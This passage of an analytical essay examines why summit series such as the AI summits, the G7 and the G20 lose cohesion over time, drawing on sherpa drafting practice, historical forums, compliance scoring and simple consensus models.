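# The durability and cohesion of AI summits

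## Summits, consensus and the history of meetings between leaders

A summit is a meeting between heads of state or government, or between ministers standing in for them. Some summits happen only once, while others are part of a summit series, in which high-level meetings are held on the same subject, usually with a new host each time. In many large forums of this kind, agreement becomes harder to reach as the years pass, which raises the questions of why that happens and whether forums with a single subject hold together better.

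The series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI) began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments discussed the safety of advanced AI (systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence). They met again in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts shifted the emphasis from safety to adoption and investment, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, declined to sign the one in Paris. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts the February 2026 summit in New Delhi as the fourth in the series, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives 21 and 22 June 2027 as the dates of the fifth.

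Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems, so a joint statement has little effect on the technology without both governments' support. It also does little to change anyone's conduct unless someone later checks whether the promises were kept.

Older summits offer a longer record. The best known are the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Both are general-purpose forums, whose members may put any subject on the agenda. A single-issue forum deals with one subject, such as nuclear security or AI.

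### How officials write a summit text

Leaders approve summit texts but rarely draft them. They leave that to their sherpas, officials who negotiate on their behalf and are named after the guides on Himalayan climbs. The host's sherpa normally leads the drafting.

Kirton, in *The Significance of the Seven-Power Summit*, described how the G7's sherpas prepared for a summit as of 1989. They first met in the autumn before it and told one another what their leaders wanted and what domestic politics ruled out. In early winter they discussed the summit's agenda and structure, and about two months later what the final text might contain. By the fourth meeting, in the last month, they were working on the wording of a "thematic paper", in effect a draft communiqué. The number of meetings varies, with five before the Naples summit of 1994 and only three before Halifax a year later, according to the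 G8 Research Group's *The Documentation of the G7/G8 System* (1998).

When delegations disagree, the disputed words appear in the draft in square brackets. Suppose one government wants AI developers to promise that they "shall" publish their safety tests and another will accept only "should consider". Both versions stay in the draft, each in brackets, until one side gives way, the sherpas delete the sentence, or they find a phrase vague enough for each side to interpret as it likes. Kirton noted that this process produced mangled English and pushed precise national commitments into an appendix. Outsiders rarely see the brackets, but in June 1995 a Canadian member of parliament, Nelson Riis, gave the press a draft of the Halifax communiqué, so readers could compare the unsettled passages with the wording the leaders finally approved.

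Sherpas settle most of the bracketed text during the last night and leave the rest for the leaders to resolve in their closing sessions. The host then presents the result. These final negotiations have not become shorter. At the G20 in Osaka in 2019, sherpas who had worked for two days without a break decided to stand for the rest of the meeting to stay awake, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Multilateralism Is Dead. Long Live the G-7*. Before the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, they needed more than five days and finished at 8:30 in the morning, according to Fabricius (2025), *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit*.

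Sherpas can also win a government's consent by adding text it wants to the communiqué. The G8 Research Group cites an observer who compared the communiqué to a Christmas tree on which each country hangs its own ornament. In a related practice, which negotiation theorists call issue linkage, negotiators join several issues in one bargain so that a government that loses on one gains on another. Sherpas have fewer such concessions to offer when a forum covers a single subject.

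### Communiqués, opt-in declarations and chair's summaries

The process can end in three kinds of text, and the difference between them matters most when a government says no.

*G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) counts G7 texts and defines a communiqué as an outcome document that all the leaders negotiated and agreed on by consensus. Under consensus, a text passes if no member formally objects. One objection blocks it, because the text is issued in the name of the whole group, and the group cannot speak for a member who has publicly refused. A reluctant government can therefore demand changes to the wording in return for not objecting, and the others must decide how much to concede to get a text at all.

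With an opt-in declaration, by contrast, each government decides for itself whether to sign, and no signature depends on another. The United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, but 61 countries and regional blocs did, by CSIS's count. The French presidency expected that more might join within hours, according to Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The list of signatories can also grow after a summit ends. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organizations had backed the New Delhi text on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91.

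This makes an opt-in declaration hard to block, and probably also makes it easier to refuse. A leader who doesn't sign avoids the blame for wrecking the summit that comes with blocking a communiqué. The host also has less reason to rewrite the text for that leader.

In the third case the host issues a chair's summary in its own name. The summary may contain views that some participants never accepted, so guests cannot veto it and are not bound by it. Hosts often issue one when participants cannot agree on a joint text, but a summary does not by itself prove disagreement. Warren and Koch count 22 chair's summaries and 232 communiqués at G7 and G8 summits between 1975 and 2024. The first summary came from Ottawa in 1981, and several summits produced both a summary and a communiqué. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no year up to then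 in which leaders had prepared a declaration, failed to agree on it at the summit and issued a summary instead. According to Kirton, hosts could also use their own statements to help a colleague by raising an issue that the group had refused to endorse.

### Durability, cohesion and depth

People who call a summit series a success may mean that it still meets, that its members agree, or that it changes what governments do. A series can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another.

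A forum is durable if it keeps meeting at a comparable political level. Measuring durability involves counting the meetings, looking for gaps and checking who attended. If presidents attended at first and deputy ministers attend ten years later, the forum has survived but its durability has declined.

A summit is cohesive if its members, above all the most powerful, publicly endorse the same text. For an opt-in declaration, the list of signatories gives a first measure of cohesion, provided one considers who is missing as well as how many signed. Communiqués are harder to assess because all members endorse them by definition, and a count of adopted texts misses any later withdrawal of support. Warren and Koch record every document of the G7's 2018 summit in Canada as collectively agreed, although agreement on the communiqué lasted only a few hours. President Donald Trump then withdrew American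 support from it, as Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018) reported.

Depth is how far a text commits governments to do what they would not have done anyway. The idea comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* was a response to scholars impressed by how well states keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. It uses the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra with far fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than a well-rehearsed one. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestra now plays easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they promised little.

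Measuring an agreement's depth requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. The choice can determine the result. If a country's tariffs were already falling by two points a year, a promise to cut them by two points next year counts as progress against the first baseline but not the second.

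Their model also shows why deep agreements are hard to reach. Two states would each set a tariff of 100 percent if left alone. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts deepen. The only deterrent is that the victim will raise its own tariff again for a time. With the values they chose (each state values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now), a cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but deeper agreements should need heavier punishments wherever states can gain by cheating. Summit declarations carry no penalties, so on this reasoning they should be shallow when they deal with conduct that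 governments are tempted to continue. The argument is much weaker for matters such as shared technical terms, where each state does best by doing what the others do.

The AI series already shows the three measures diverging. It has been durable without much cohesion. It went on to New Delhi after the two refusals in Paris, although some European officials had told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits. It also has hosts for two more rounds, as Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland in 2028. The number of endorsers rose again in New Delhi, but CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* described what they endorsed as a set of voluntary principles, so a government could sign without changing anything.

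### The Concert of Europe and the League of Nations

Regular meetings between the leaders of great powers go back to the end of the Napoleonic Wars. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, the victors redrew the map of Europe, and in November 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to keep meeting at fixed intervals. They admitted France, the defeated enemy, in 1818. The arrangement, which became known as the Concert of Europe, had no secretariat and hardly any written procedure.

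Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, reduces the Concert's working rules to four. The great powers claimed a special rank, would change borders only together, would meet when trouble arose, and would favor only conservative, non-revolutionary governments. Frequent contact also led to a custom that no great power should be publicly humiliated, so the powers would not invite a lesser state to a meeting if it was the enemy of one of them. Fear of another Napoleon and of another revolution held the group together. The results were considerable, as Russia repeatedly refrained from taking advantage of the weakening Ottoman Empire, and no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859.

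The fourth rule, which the treaties of 1815 had left vague, caused the damage. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, and Castlereagh, his British counterpart, each probably believed that his own reading had prevailed. This ambiguity was useful until revolutions broke out in several countries in 1820. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau and declared that they would bring revolutionary states back into line, by force if necessary. Castlereagh answered that intervention might be justified in a particular case but could not become the general purpose of the alliance, and the two sides never settled the disagreement.

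Cohesion on this issue was gone by 1820, and after 1822 the leaders and foreign ministers almost stopped meeting in person. Their ambassadors, however, kept holding conferences until shortly before the First World War. Lascurettes counts 26 meetings in all, fewer than ten of them between leaders or foreign ministers. Some of the Concert's best work, including the restraint of Russia in its wars with the Ottomans, came after the split. The powers had in effect agreed to disagree about revolutions and kept cooperating on borders, but this did not prevent the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought Russia. Historians still dispute whether the Concert ended in the 1820s, in the middle of the century or in 1914. The essay in Engelsberg Ideas' *How to renew world order* attributes the final collapse to neglect, because the powers failed to adapt a basically sound system to new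 challenges.

Realist scholars, who explain international politics by power and self-interest, doubt that the Concert changed anyone's behavior. If the borders of 1815 suited every great power, then the powers kept the peace because they wanted to, and their agreements had little depth. Lascurettes thinks the record of restraint is evidence against this view, and a power that passes up easy territorial gains does seem to be making a sacrifice. But the test set by Downs and colleagues requires a comparison with what would have happened without the Concert, which nobody can observe.

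President Woodrow Wilson wanted the League of Nations, founded in 1920, to be the opposite of the Vienna system. Small states had seats beside great ones, a treaty set out the duties of members, and a permanent secretariat worked in Geneva. The memory of the war and a promise of mutual protection held the members together. Most decisions needed unanimity, so an aggressor's friends could often delay action, but the absence of major powers hurt the League more. The United States never joined. Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving, and Italy followed in 1937. The secretariat carried on, and the League dissolved itself only in 1946, years after it had lost any power to keep the peace. Franklin Roosevelt drew on the Concert when he designed the United Nations Security Council, in which the great powers again have a special rank.

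The League was a formal intergovernmental organization, meaning a body of at least three states with a founding agreement, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. The Concert was closer to what Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, call an informal one, a group of states that share a purpose and meet regularly, without a binding treaty and usually without their own secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal organizations when they want speed and flexibility and want to avoid binding commitments. The drawback is weak institutional memory. Some groups compensate with a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together.

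### From Cold War summits to the G20

Winston Churchill called for a "parley at the summit" with the Soviet Union in 1950, and the word stuck. The meetings that followed were mostly between two sides, or simply two leaders, and were prompted by the danger of nuclear war. A two-sided summit cannot produce an agreement with fewer signatories, so one refusal ends it, as in Paris in 1960, when Nikita Khrushchev broke off a four-power summit after Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane. Negotiations could still succeed after a failed meeting. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left Reykjavik in 1986 without an agreement, but the next year they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Measured by depth, that treaty outranks almost anything a larger summit has produced. These summits lost their original purpose when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

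The G7 began in November 1975, when the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, invited the leaders of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan to the château of Rambouillet. Oil prices had quadrupled and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates had broken down. Canada joined a year later. Several of the founders had known one another as finance ministers, and Kirton suggests that they wanted to recreate as leaders a forum they had enjoyed as ministers. Shared economic fears, similar political systems and small numbers held the group together.

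The G7's success widened its agenda. French governments argued for years that the summit should stick to economics, but leaders found politics easier to discuss than exchange rates, and from 1978 they also issued statements on political subjects. The Rambouillet summit produced one text, while Sea Island in 2004 produced nineteen by Warren and Koch's count. The G7 thus grew from a fairly narrow forum into a general-purpose one without anybody deciding that it should, which is a reason not to assume that a forum will keep its original scope. The focus of the AI summits also changed, moving from safety to investment in the series' first fifteen months.

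Membership also grew gradually. In the mid-1990s the G7 brought Russia into its political discussions, which the host reported in a chairman's statement. The G8 Research Group presumed that this statement required less complete consensus than the communiqué, which was not issued on behalf of all eight countries until 1997. The chairman's statement let the group include Russia before having to agree with it on everything. The other members excluded Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea.

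The G20 also started as a meeting of finance officials, in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, because the G7 countries could no longer steady the world economy without China and the other large emerging economies. Fear of a depression held a very mixed group together. As the fear faded, members filled the agenda with other subjects. An account from IISD, a Canadian think tank, describes twelve working groups in one year of preparations, on topics including green finance and sustainability.

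The end of the Cold War made room for summits on single subjects. Leaders met on children in New York in 1990, on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, on social development in Copenhagen in 1995 and on food in Rome in 1996. A shared subject, a fixed date and press attention brought them together, but most of these gatherings did not continue after the leaders went home. Rio shows how much a summit's durability depended on the agreements and institutions it left behind. Vabulas and Snidal point out that its long action plan, Agenda 21, and its principles on forests were precise but not legally binding, and had no organization attached to them. Governments at Rio also signed the climate convention, a treaty with a secretariat, and its members have held conferences nearly every year since 1995.

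The AI summits resemble the first half of Rio more than the second. They may not even count as an informal organization, since Vabulas and Snidal exclude conference series whose participants are guests rather than members. Each host has decided whom to invite. Britain capped its summit at about a hundred people from some thirty countries, while France received more than a thousand people from over a hundred countries.

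## How general-purpose summits come to disagree in public

Unlike the AI summits, the G7 and the G20 have fixed members, so their texts can be used to check whether agreement declines as a forum ages. The table sorts their regular leaders' summits since 2008, the year the G20's leaders first met, by outcome. A general text is one that covers the main business of the summit, and it records dissent if it names a member that disagrees or attributes a position to only some of the members.

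| Outcome | G7 (G8 until 2013) | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| General text, no recorded dissent | 2008–2016; 2019 (one page); 2020 (by video); 2021–2024 | 2008–2016 (eleven summits); 2021; 2023; 2024 |
| General text recording dissent | 2017; 2018 (the US then withdrew its endorsement) | 2017–2020; 2022 |
| General text adopted in a member's absence and against its wishes | None | 2025 |
| Statements on single subjects and a chair's summary | 2025 | None |
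| Statements on single subjects only | 2026 | None |
| No joint text | None | None |

All 20 summits from 2008 to 2016 ended in a general text without recorded dissent, but only nine of the next 19 did. Both forums changed suddenly in 2017, when the G7 was 42 years old and the leaders' G20 was nine. The timing fits American politics much better than it fits the forums' age, which should have split the G7 long before. Donald Trump was president during 11 of the 19 later summits, and only two of those produced a general text without recorded dissent. Under Joe Biden, seven of eight did, and the exception was the first G20 summit after Russia invaded Ukraine. There have been too few changes of government to show whether Trump caused the split or whether the discontents that elected him would have caused it under another president.

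Summits also recorded dissent before 2008. At the G7's Bonn summit in 1985, France would not accept a date for new trade talks, and the leaders wrote that "most of us" wanted them to begin in 1986. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, grades the Bonn summit an E and the next one a B+, so a forum can recover from a bad year.

Leaders' declarations probably understate disagreement, because hosts and sherpas will accept almost any wording to keep a summit from failing. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G20* lists a leaders' declaration for every regular G20 summit from Osaka in 2019 to Johannesburg in 2025. Ministers have less to lose, and they fail to agree on a text more often. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto records chair's summaries from the first 2025 meetings of both the foreign ministers and the finance ministers. *China's objections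 derail G20 finance statement* (Brown, 2026) reports that several finance meetings since 2022 also ended without a communiqué.

### Quarrels that began elsewhere

Russia was due to host the G8 in Sochi in June 2014. In March it annexed Crimea, which had never been on the G8's agenda. Six days later the other seven leaders met in The Hague and announced that they would skip Sochi and meet in Brussels instead. They also suspended their participation in the G8 until Russia changed course. In Brussels they adopted a full declaration. Removing Russia restored the group's cohesion at once, but it left the seven without a regular meeting with the government whose conduct worried them most.

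The G20 could not exclude Russia in the same way, because Russia had support among the other members. When the foreign minister of Australia, that year's host, hinted that Vladimir Putin might not be admitted, the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that no single member could decide the G20's character, and Putin attended the summit in Brisbane.

The same problem returned in a worse form after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ministerial meetings under Indonesia's G20 presidency ended without agreed communiqués, and many diplomats expected the leaders' summit in Bali that November to fail as well. The sherpas quoted a UN General Assembly resolution, supported by 141 states, that deplored Russia's aggression, so that the G20 could repeat a judgment already made elsewhere. They then wrote that "most members" strongly condemned the war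 and that there were "other views". Russia could let this pass because the text did not say that Russia had joined the condemnation.

The compromise lasted a few months. In February 2023 Russia and China refused to repeat the Bali paragraphs at a finance meeting in India, so India issued a chair's summary with a footnote naming both countries. The Indian presidency then drafted new wording for the New Delhi summit in September. Leaders declared that all states must refrain from using force to seize territory, without saying who had done so, and dropped the sentence about most members condemning the war. All members endorsed the declaration, but Ukraine's foreign ministry said the G20 had nothing to be proud of.

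New Delhi was more cohesive than Bali if measured by the number of signatures. But its text was weaker because it left out the position of most members, which the Bali text had included. A series of summits can therefore appear more cohesive by this measure while the members agree on less.

### A new government at Charlevoix

In May 2016 President Barack Obama joined the other G7 leaders in promising to bring the Paris Agreement on climate change into force. A year later, at Taormina in Italy, the leaders recorded that the United States was reviewing its policy and could not join the consensus on climate. The American position changed because voters had elected Donald Trump, not because the country's interests in the climate had changed much.

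Trade made matters worse at the summit in Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018. A week before it opened, Trump had extended tariffs on steel and aluminum to Canada and the European Union, citing national security. The sherpas nevertheless produced a communiqué, with a separate paragraph on climate for the United States and praise for a rules-based trading system. There had been an argument over whether to write "a" or "the" before "rules-based". Trump left early to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. The Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, then told reporters that the tariffs were insulting and that Canadians would not be pushed around. Trump responded from his plane. He called Trudeau dishonest and weak and said he had told American officials not to endorse the communiqué.

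The consensus collapsed even though the negotiators had settled the wording. This shows how much a consensus text depends on each leader's continued support, since only embarrassment deters a leader from withdrawing.

Leadership turnover cannot by itself explain disunity, since G7 countries change leaders often. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) found that a country's votes in the UN General Assembly shift most when the new leader relies on different social groups for support than the old one did. The effect was stronger in non-democracies. Summit experience matters less than one might expect. As Kirton notes, only one leader at the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France, was a newcomer, and the host still did not attempt a general communiqué.

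### The United States and China

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies around the Pacific. When its leaders met in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, in November 2018, they had issued a joint declaration every year since 1993. The two largest members, the United States and China, had spent that summer raising tariffs on each other's goods. In openly hostile speeches on the first day, Xi Jinping attacked protectionism and Vice President Mike Pence warned the region about Chinese loans.

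In the draft declaration, members promised to fight protectionism, "including all unfair trade practices". Chinese negotiators took this as an accusation and would not accept it, though American officials said the other 20 members would. According to press reports, Chinese officials tried to enter the office of the host's foreign minister to argue about the text, and left when someone called the police. China denied this account. For the first time in APEC's history, the summit ended without a declaration, and the host later issued a chair's statement.

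China had accepted almost the same phrase at the G20 in Hamburg sixteen months earlier, but in the middle of a trade war the phrase had become a criticism of China. Such rivalry makes old compromises unusable, which harms a forum more than a disagreement over something new.

Disagreement does not always prevent a joint text, however. Two weeks after Port Moresby, the United States and China both endorsed a G20 declaration in Buenos Aires that left out the word "protectionism" and said only that the trading system was falling short of its objectives. Trump and Xi agreed on a tariff truce at dinner that evening. APEC also survived, and its leaders met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026.

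In September 2026 the G20's finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, and China was again the only holdout. Brown reports that it objected to four sections, including two on economies that depend heavily on exports and one on restructuring government debt. The United States, as host, published the text as a chair's statement and noted that every member but China had agreed to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented this as a success, calling it "incredible to get 19 countries to agree to anything". A host that wants to isolate a rival can benefit more from a failed communiqué than from a bland one that every member accepts.

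### Boycott and exclusion in the G20

South Africa chose solidarity, equality and sustainability as the themes of its 2025 G20 presidency. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, skipped the foreign ministers' meeting that February because he saw these themes as a euphemism for diversity programs and climate policy, according to CFR, an American think tank. Trump then announced that no American official would attend the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, citing the false claim that South Africa was permitting a genocide of white farmers.

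The boycott raised the question of whether a member that stays away can still block a consensus text, and the G20 has no written rule on this. The United States thought it could, and told South Africa to issue nothing stronger than a chair's statement. *G20 Declaration* (Hassen, 2025) reported that the leaders adopted a declaration on 22 November, the first day of the summit, by a consensus of those attending and despite American attempts to stop it. However, not everyone attending agreed, as Argentina had sent its foreign minister, who said that his government could not endorse the text.

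Each side accused the other of breaking the rules. Rubio (2025), in *America Welcomes a New G20*, wrote that South Africa had routinely ignored American objections to texts that were supposed to be based on consensus. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the charge, according to SAnews' *Lamola responds to US criticism, defends SA’s G20 Presidency*. The two governments even quarreled over the ceremony for handing over the G20 presidency. The United States offered to send an embassy official, but South Africa refused to let its president hand over to someone so junior. The handover took place later in a government building, according to the Associated Press article *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), published by Naharnet.

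Within days Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20, which the United States would host. The host sends the invitations, and the G20 has no treaty or membership committee South Africa could appeal to. Every member except South Africa sent someone to the sherpa meeting that opened the American presidency in December 2025, according to the State Department's list in LatestLY. France defended South Africa's rights as a member, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*, but still attended. Five members had been enough to keep Russia in the G20 in 2014, but by 2026 objecting meant offending the United States. South Africa's own finance minister spoke of taking a holiday from the G20 until Britain took over the presidency.

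The host also controlled the agenda. Rubio cut the work to four working groups and three themes: less regulation, secure energy supplies and new technology. By July, according to The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026), officials were describing the leaders' summit, due in Miami in mid-December 2026, as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. The heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations were not invited either, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026).

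The guest list did not shrink much, although Bessent had complained that the G20 had "become the G100" and a smaller meeting might have been easier to manage. Trump spoke of 14 or 15 additional leaders, and Averre (2026), in *The Rules of Trump’s G20 Depend on Who’s Asking*, names Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam among the countries he invited. Putin received an invitation, but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not. An adviser to Trump defended this by pointing out that Ukraine was not a member, to which Averre objects that South Africa is one.

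A host that picks the participants can make consensus easier by leaving out a government likely to object, but the resulting agreement is weaker evidence of the forum's cohesion. South Africa's exclusion may last only one year, since it says that it remains a member and will attend when Britain hosts in 2027. Later hosts still have a precedent for doing the same.

### When refusal pays at home

One way to think about these cases is as a two-level game, a model Robert Putnam proposed in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders at a summit bargain with other governments and, at the same time, with legislators, voters, industries and their own parties at home. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the range of agreements that its domestic side would accept. Governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

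Suppose two leaders are negotiating how strict a text on trade should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. People in one country will tolerate anything from 0 to 5, and people in the other anything from 4 to 9. A text between 4 and 5 satisfies both. If an election narrows the first country's range to 0–3, no text will satisfy both, however well the two leaders get on. A narrow range, or win-set, can also help a leader bargain, since one who can plausibly say that voters will accept nothing more may win concessions. But if both sides try this, the overlap may disappear.

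Domestic politics can make agreements possible as well as prevent them. Putnam's main example is the successful Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but were too weak to win the argument alone. They won because the summit let them present the policy as part of a bargain.

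A summit declaration needs no vote in parliament, so people at home judge it mainly by whether it makes their leader look good. Publicly refusing to sign should therefore help a leader whose supporters dislike the text or the group behind it, and would not notice any loss if it failed. Both conditions held in Johannesburg. Trump's supporters opposed the subjects the declaration covered, and no American lost a job or a contract because the text went unsigned. The United States is also so large that the other members could hardly punish it. A smaller country has to worry more about losing loans, trade or an invitation.

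Charlevoix is more complicated because two leaders were trying to impress people outside the summit. Trudeau aimed his remarks at Canadians angry about the tariffs, and they made it harder for Trump to look strong if he did not answer. Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, added the next day that the president could not appear weak just before meeting Kim. As a foreign adversary, Kim does not fit neatly into either of Putnam's levels.

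Weak support at home can also push a leader toward agreement. Kirton argues that Trump accommodated his colleagues on Iran and Ukraine at Evian because his poll ratings were very low and congressional elections were only months away. This is plausible, but an unpopular president might equally have picked a fight to please loyal supporters. The two-level game could explain that too, since almost any result can be explained afterward by supposing a suitable win-set. It is more useful for working out in advance which text a leader could defend at home.

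### Whether open dissent keeps a forum alive

Public disagreement may also hold a forum together, since it lets a member stay without signing what it opposes. The best evidence comes from the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017, a month after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The leaders took note of the American decision in one paragraph of their declaration, and in the next the other members called the agreement irreversible. The United States accepted the rest of the declaration and repeated the arrangement for two more years. When Biden took office, the United States rejoined the consensus without having to be readmitted to the group. The Bali wording similarly let Russia stay without endorsing what it opposed.

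In both cases the dissenter helped negotiate how the text would describe its dissent. In Johannesburg the others went ahead without the United States, and the dispute moved from the wording of a text to who could attend the next meeting. This suggests that a forum tolerates dissent better when the dissenter has agreed to how it is recorded, although the hostility between the two governments might have led to the exclusion anyway.

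The G7 has recently tried to avoid recording dissent. At Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, Trump left midway, and the host issued a chair's summary alongside eight joint statements on single subjects. France went further in 2026. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026) cites Japanese reports that French officials gave up the idea of a general communiqué during the preparations so as not to expose the differences between the United States and its allies. President Emmanuel Macron said he did not want the group to become a "6+1". All members agreed to nine thematic texts, and Trump stayed to the end.

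Kirton counts 172 commitments in those texts, compared with an average of 154 at earlier summits, and calls the performance strong. The count doesn't reflect what the host gave up. Focus 2030, a French development organization, observed that climate change and gender equality disappeared from the texts under American influence. Kirton also found that the leaders affirmed democracy and human rights four times, compared with an average of 33. Omitting disputed subjects protects unity better than including a dissenting paragraph would, but the other six members are left without a joint position on subjects where they still agree.

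Judged by durability, the G7's methods have worked so far. Every member's leader has attended every annual summit since 1975, whereas six G20 leaders, including Trump, Xi and Putin, missed the Johannesburg summit. Nobody can say whether the United States would have left either forum if the other members had insisted on full agreement.

### How often governments keep summit promises

The largest body of research on whether governments do what their summit texts promise comes from the G7 Research Group in Toronto, which has published a compliance report every year since 1996. For the latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) and a team of volunteers selected 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis and searched public documents and news reports for what each member had done to fulfil them over the following year. A member scored +1 for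 full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite.

One of the 20 commitments was to explore every option for putting pressure on Russia. Six members scored +1, Japan scored 0 and the United States scored −1. The average is 5 divided by 8, or about +0.63, which the researchers convert to 81 percent on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Partial compliance by every member would have scored 50 percent, so the figure is not the share of promises kept.

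Average compliance for Kananaskis was 80 percent, down from 92 percent for the 2024 summit and 96 percent for 2023. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the divisions of 2025. The United States scored −1 on both Russia and peace in the Middle East, but its average was the same as France's and higher than Japan's. The researchers also choose different commitments to assess each year, so part of the fall may be because the commitments chosen for 2025 were harder to meet.

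The list supports that suspicion. Every member earned full marks on a promise to take "actions that support biological diversity", which almost any park or grant would satisfy. The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which required a specific document with a set of criteria. Downs and colleagues compared this problem to an orchestra playing easier music. The scores measure whether members acted as promised, but without a baseline they can't show whether the promises changed what members did.

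Other methods give much lower figures. *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) compared measurable economic promises, such as growth or inflation targets, with the results, and found that governments had achieved a little under a third of what they promised. This test was stricter in one respect but also less fair, because a government may do everything it said it would and still miss an inflation target. A sister team in Toronto scores the G20 on the three-point scale and has found average compliance a little above 70 percent. The G7's long-run average is 78 percent, and the choice of commitments could explain the difference.

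G7 members' average compliance with their AI commitments has been 92 percent since 2018, according to the G7 Research Group. The assessed commitments from Kananaskis included sustaining investment in programs that help small companies adopt AI, which governments hoping for economic growth had every reason to do anyway. The leaders made 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology at Kananaskis but reaffirmed none of them at Evian, where they also met the heads of AI companies.

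## How the number of members and the spread of their views limit agreement

Several of the texts that failed or split after 2016 did so because of a single government. China was the only holdout at Port Moresby and again at Asheville, and the United States stood alone on climate in Hamburg. Each additional member is another government that might refuse, so agreement ought to be harder to reach in a large forum than in a small one.

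In the simplest model, each of n members independently accepts a given text with probability p, so the chance that all of them accept is pⁿ. If p is 0.98, that chance is about 87 percent for seven members, 67 percent for 20, and 17 percent for 88, the number of countries and organizations that had backed the New Delhi text by 21 February 2026. For 88 members to have the same chance of full agreement as seven, p would have to be about 0.998.

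The G20's record does not fit this model. Its leaders adopted a general text without recorded dissent at all eleven summits from 2008 to 2016. If the chance of that were 67 percent at each summit, the probability of eleven in a row would be about 1 percent. A p of 0.998 would fit those years well enough, but then the probability of dissent at five of the six summits from 2017 to 2022 would be less than one in a million.

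The model wrongly assumes that governments decide independently. Allies follow each other, and a war or a financial crisis changes many governments' positions at once. If the G20's members always decided as two blocs, the chance of agreement at p = 0.98 would be 96 percent. The more serious fault is that the model treats the text as fixed, whereas sherpas change the wording until objections go away. As a forum grows, its agreements should therefore become shallower long before its members stop reaching them unanimously, and a count of adopted communiqués will miss most of that decline.

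### The most reluctant member sets the limit

In a simple model, the strength of a text is a number that starts at 0, the status quo. A text at 3 might encourage AI companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities, while one at 9 might promise laws requiring the tests and publication of the results. Member i most wants a text of strength xᵢ and likes a text less the further it is from xᵢ. A text at 2xᵢ is as far from xᵢ as the status quo is, so the member accepts anything up to 2xᵢ and prefers no text to a stronger one. Under consensus every member must accept the text, so its strength can be at most twice the lowest xᵢ.

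If seven members prefer positions of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the most reluctant accepts up to 6, then 6 is the most the group can agree on. Adding an eighth member at 1 lowers the average preference only from 6 to about 5.4, but it lowers the group's limit from 6 to 2. Adding a member at 6 instead, or even a hundred members between 3 and 9, would leave the limit at 6.

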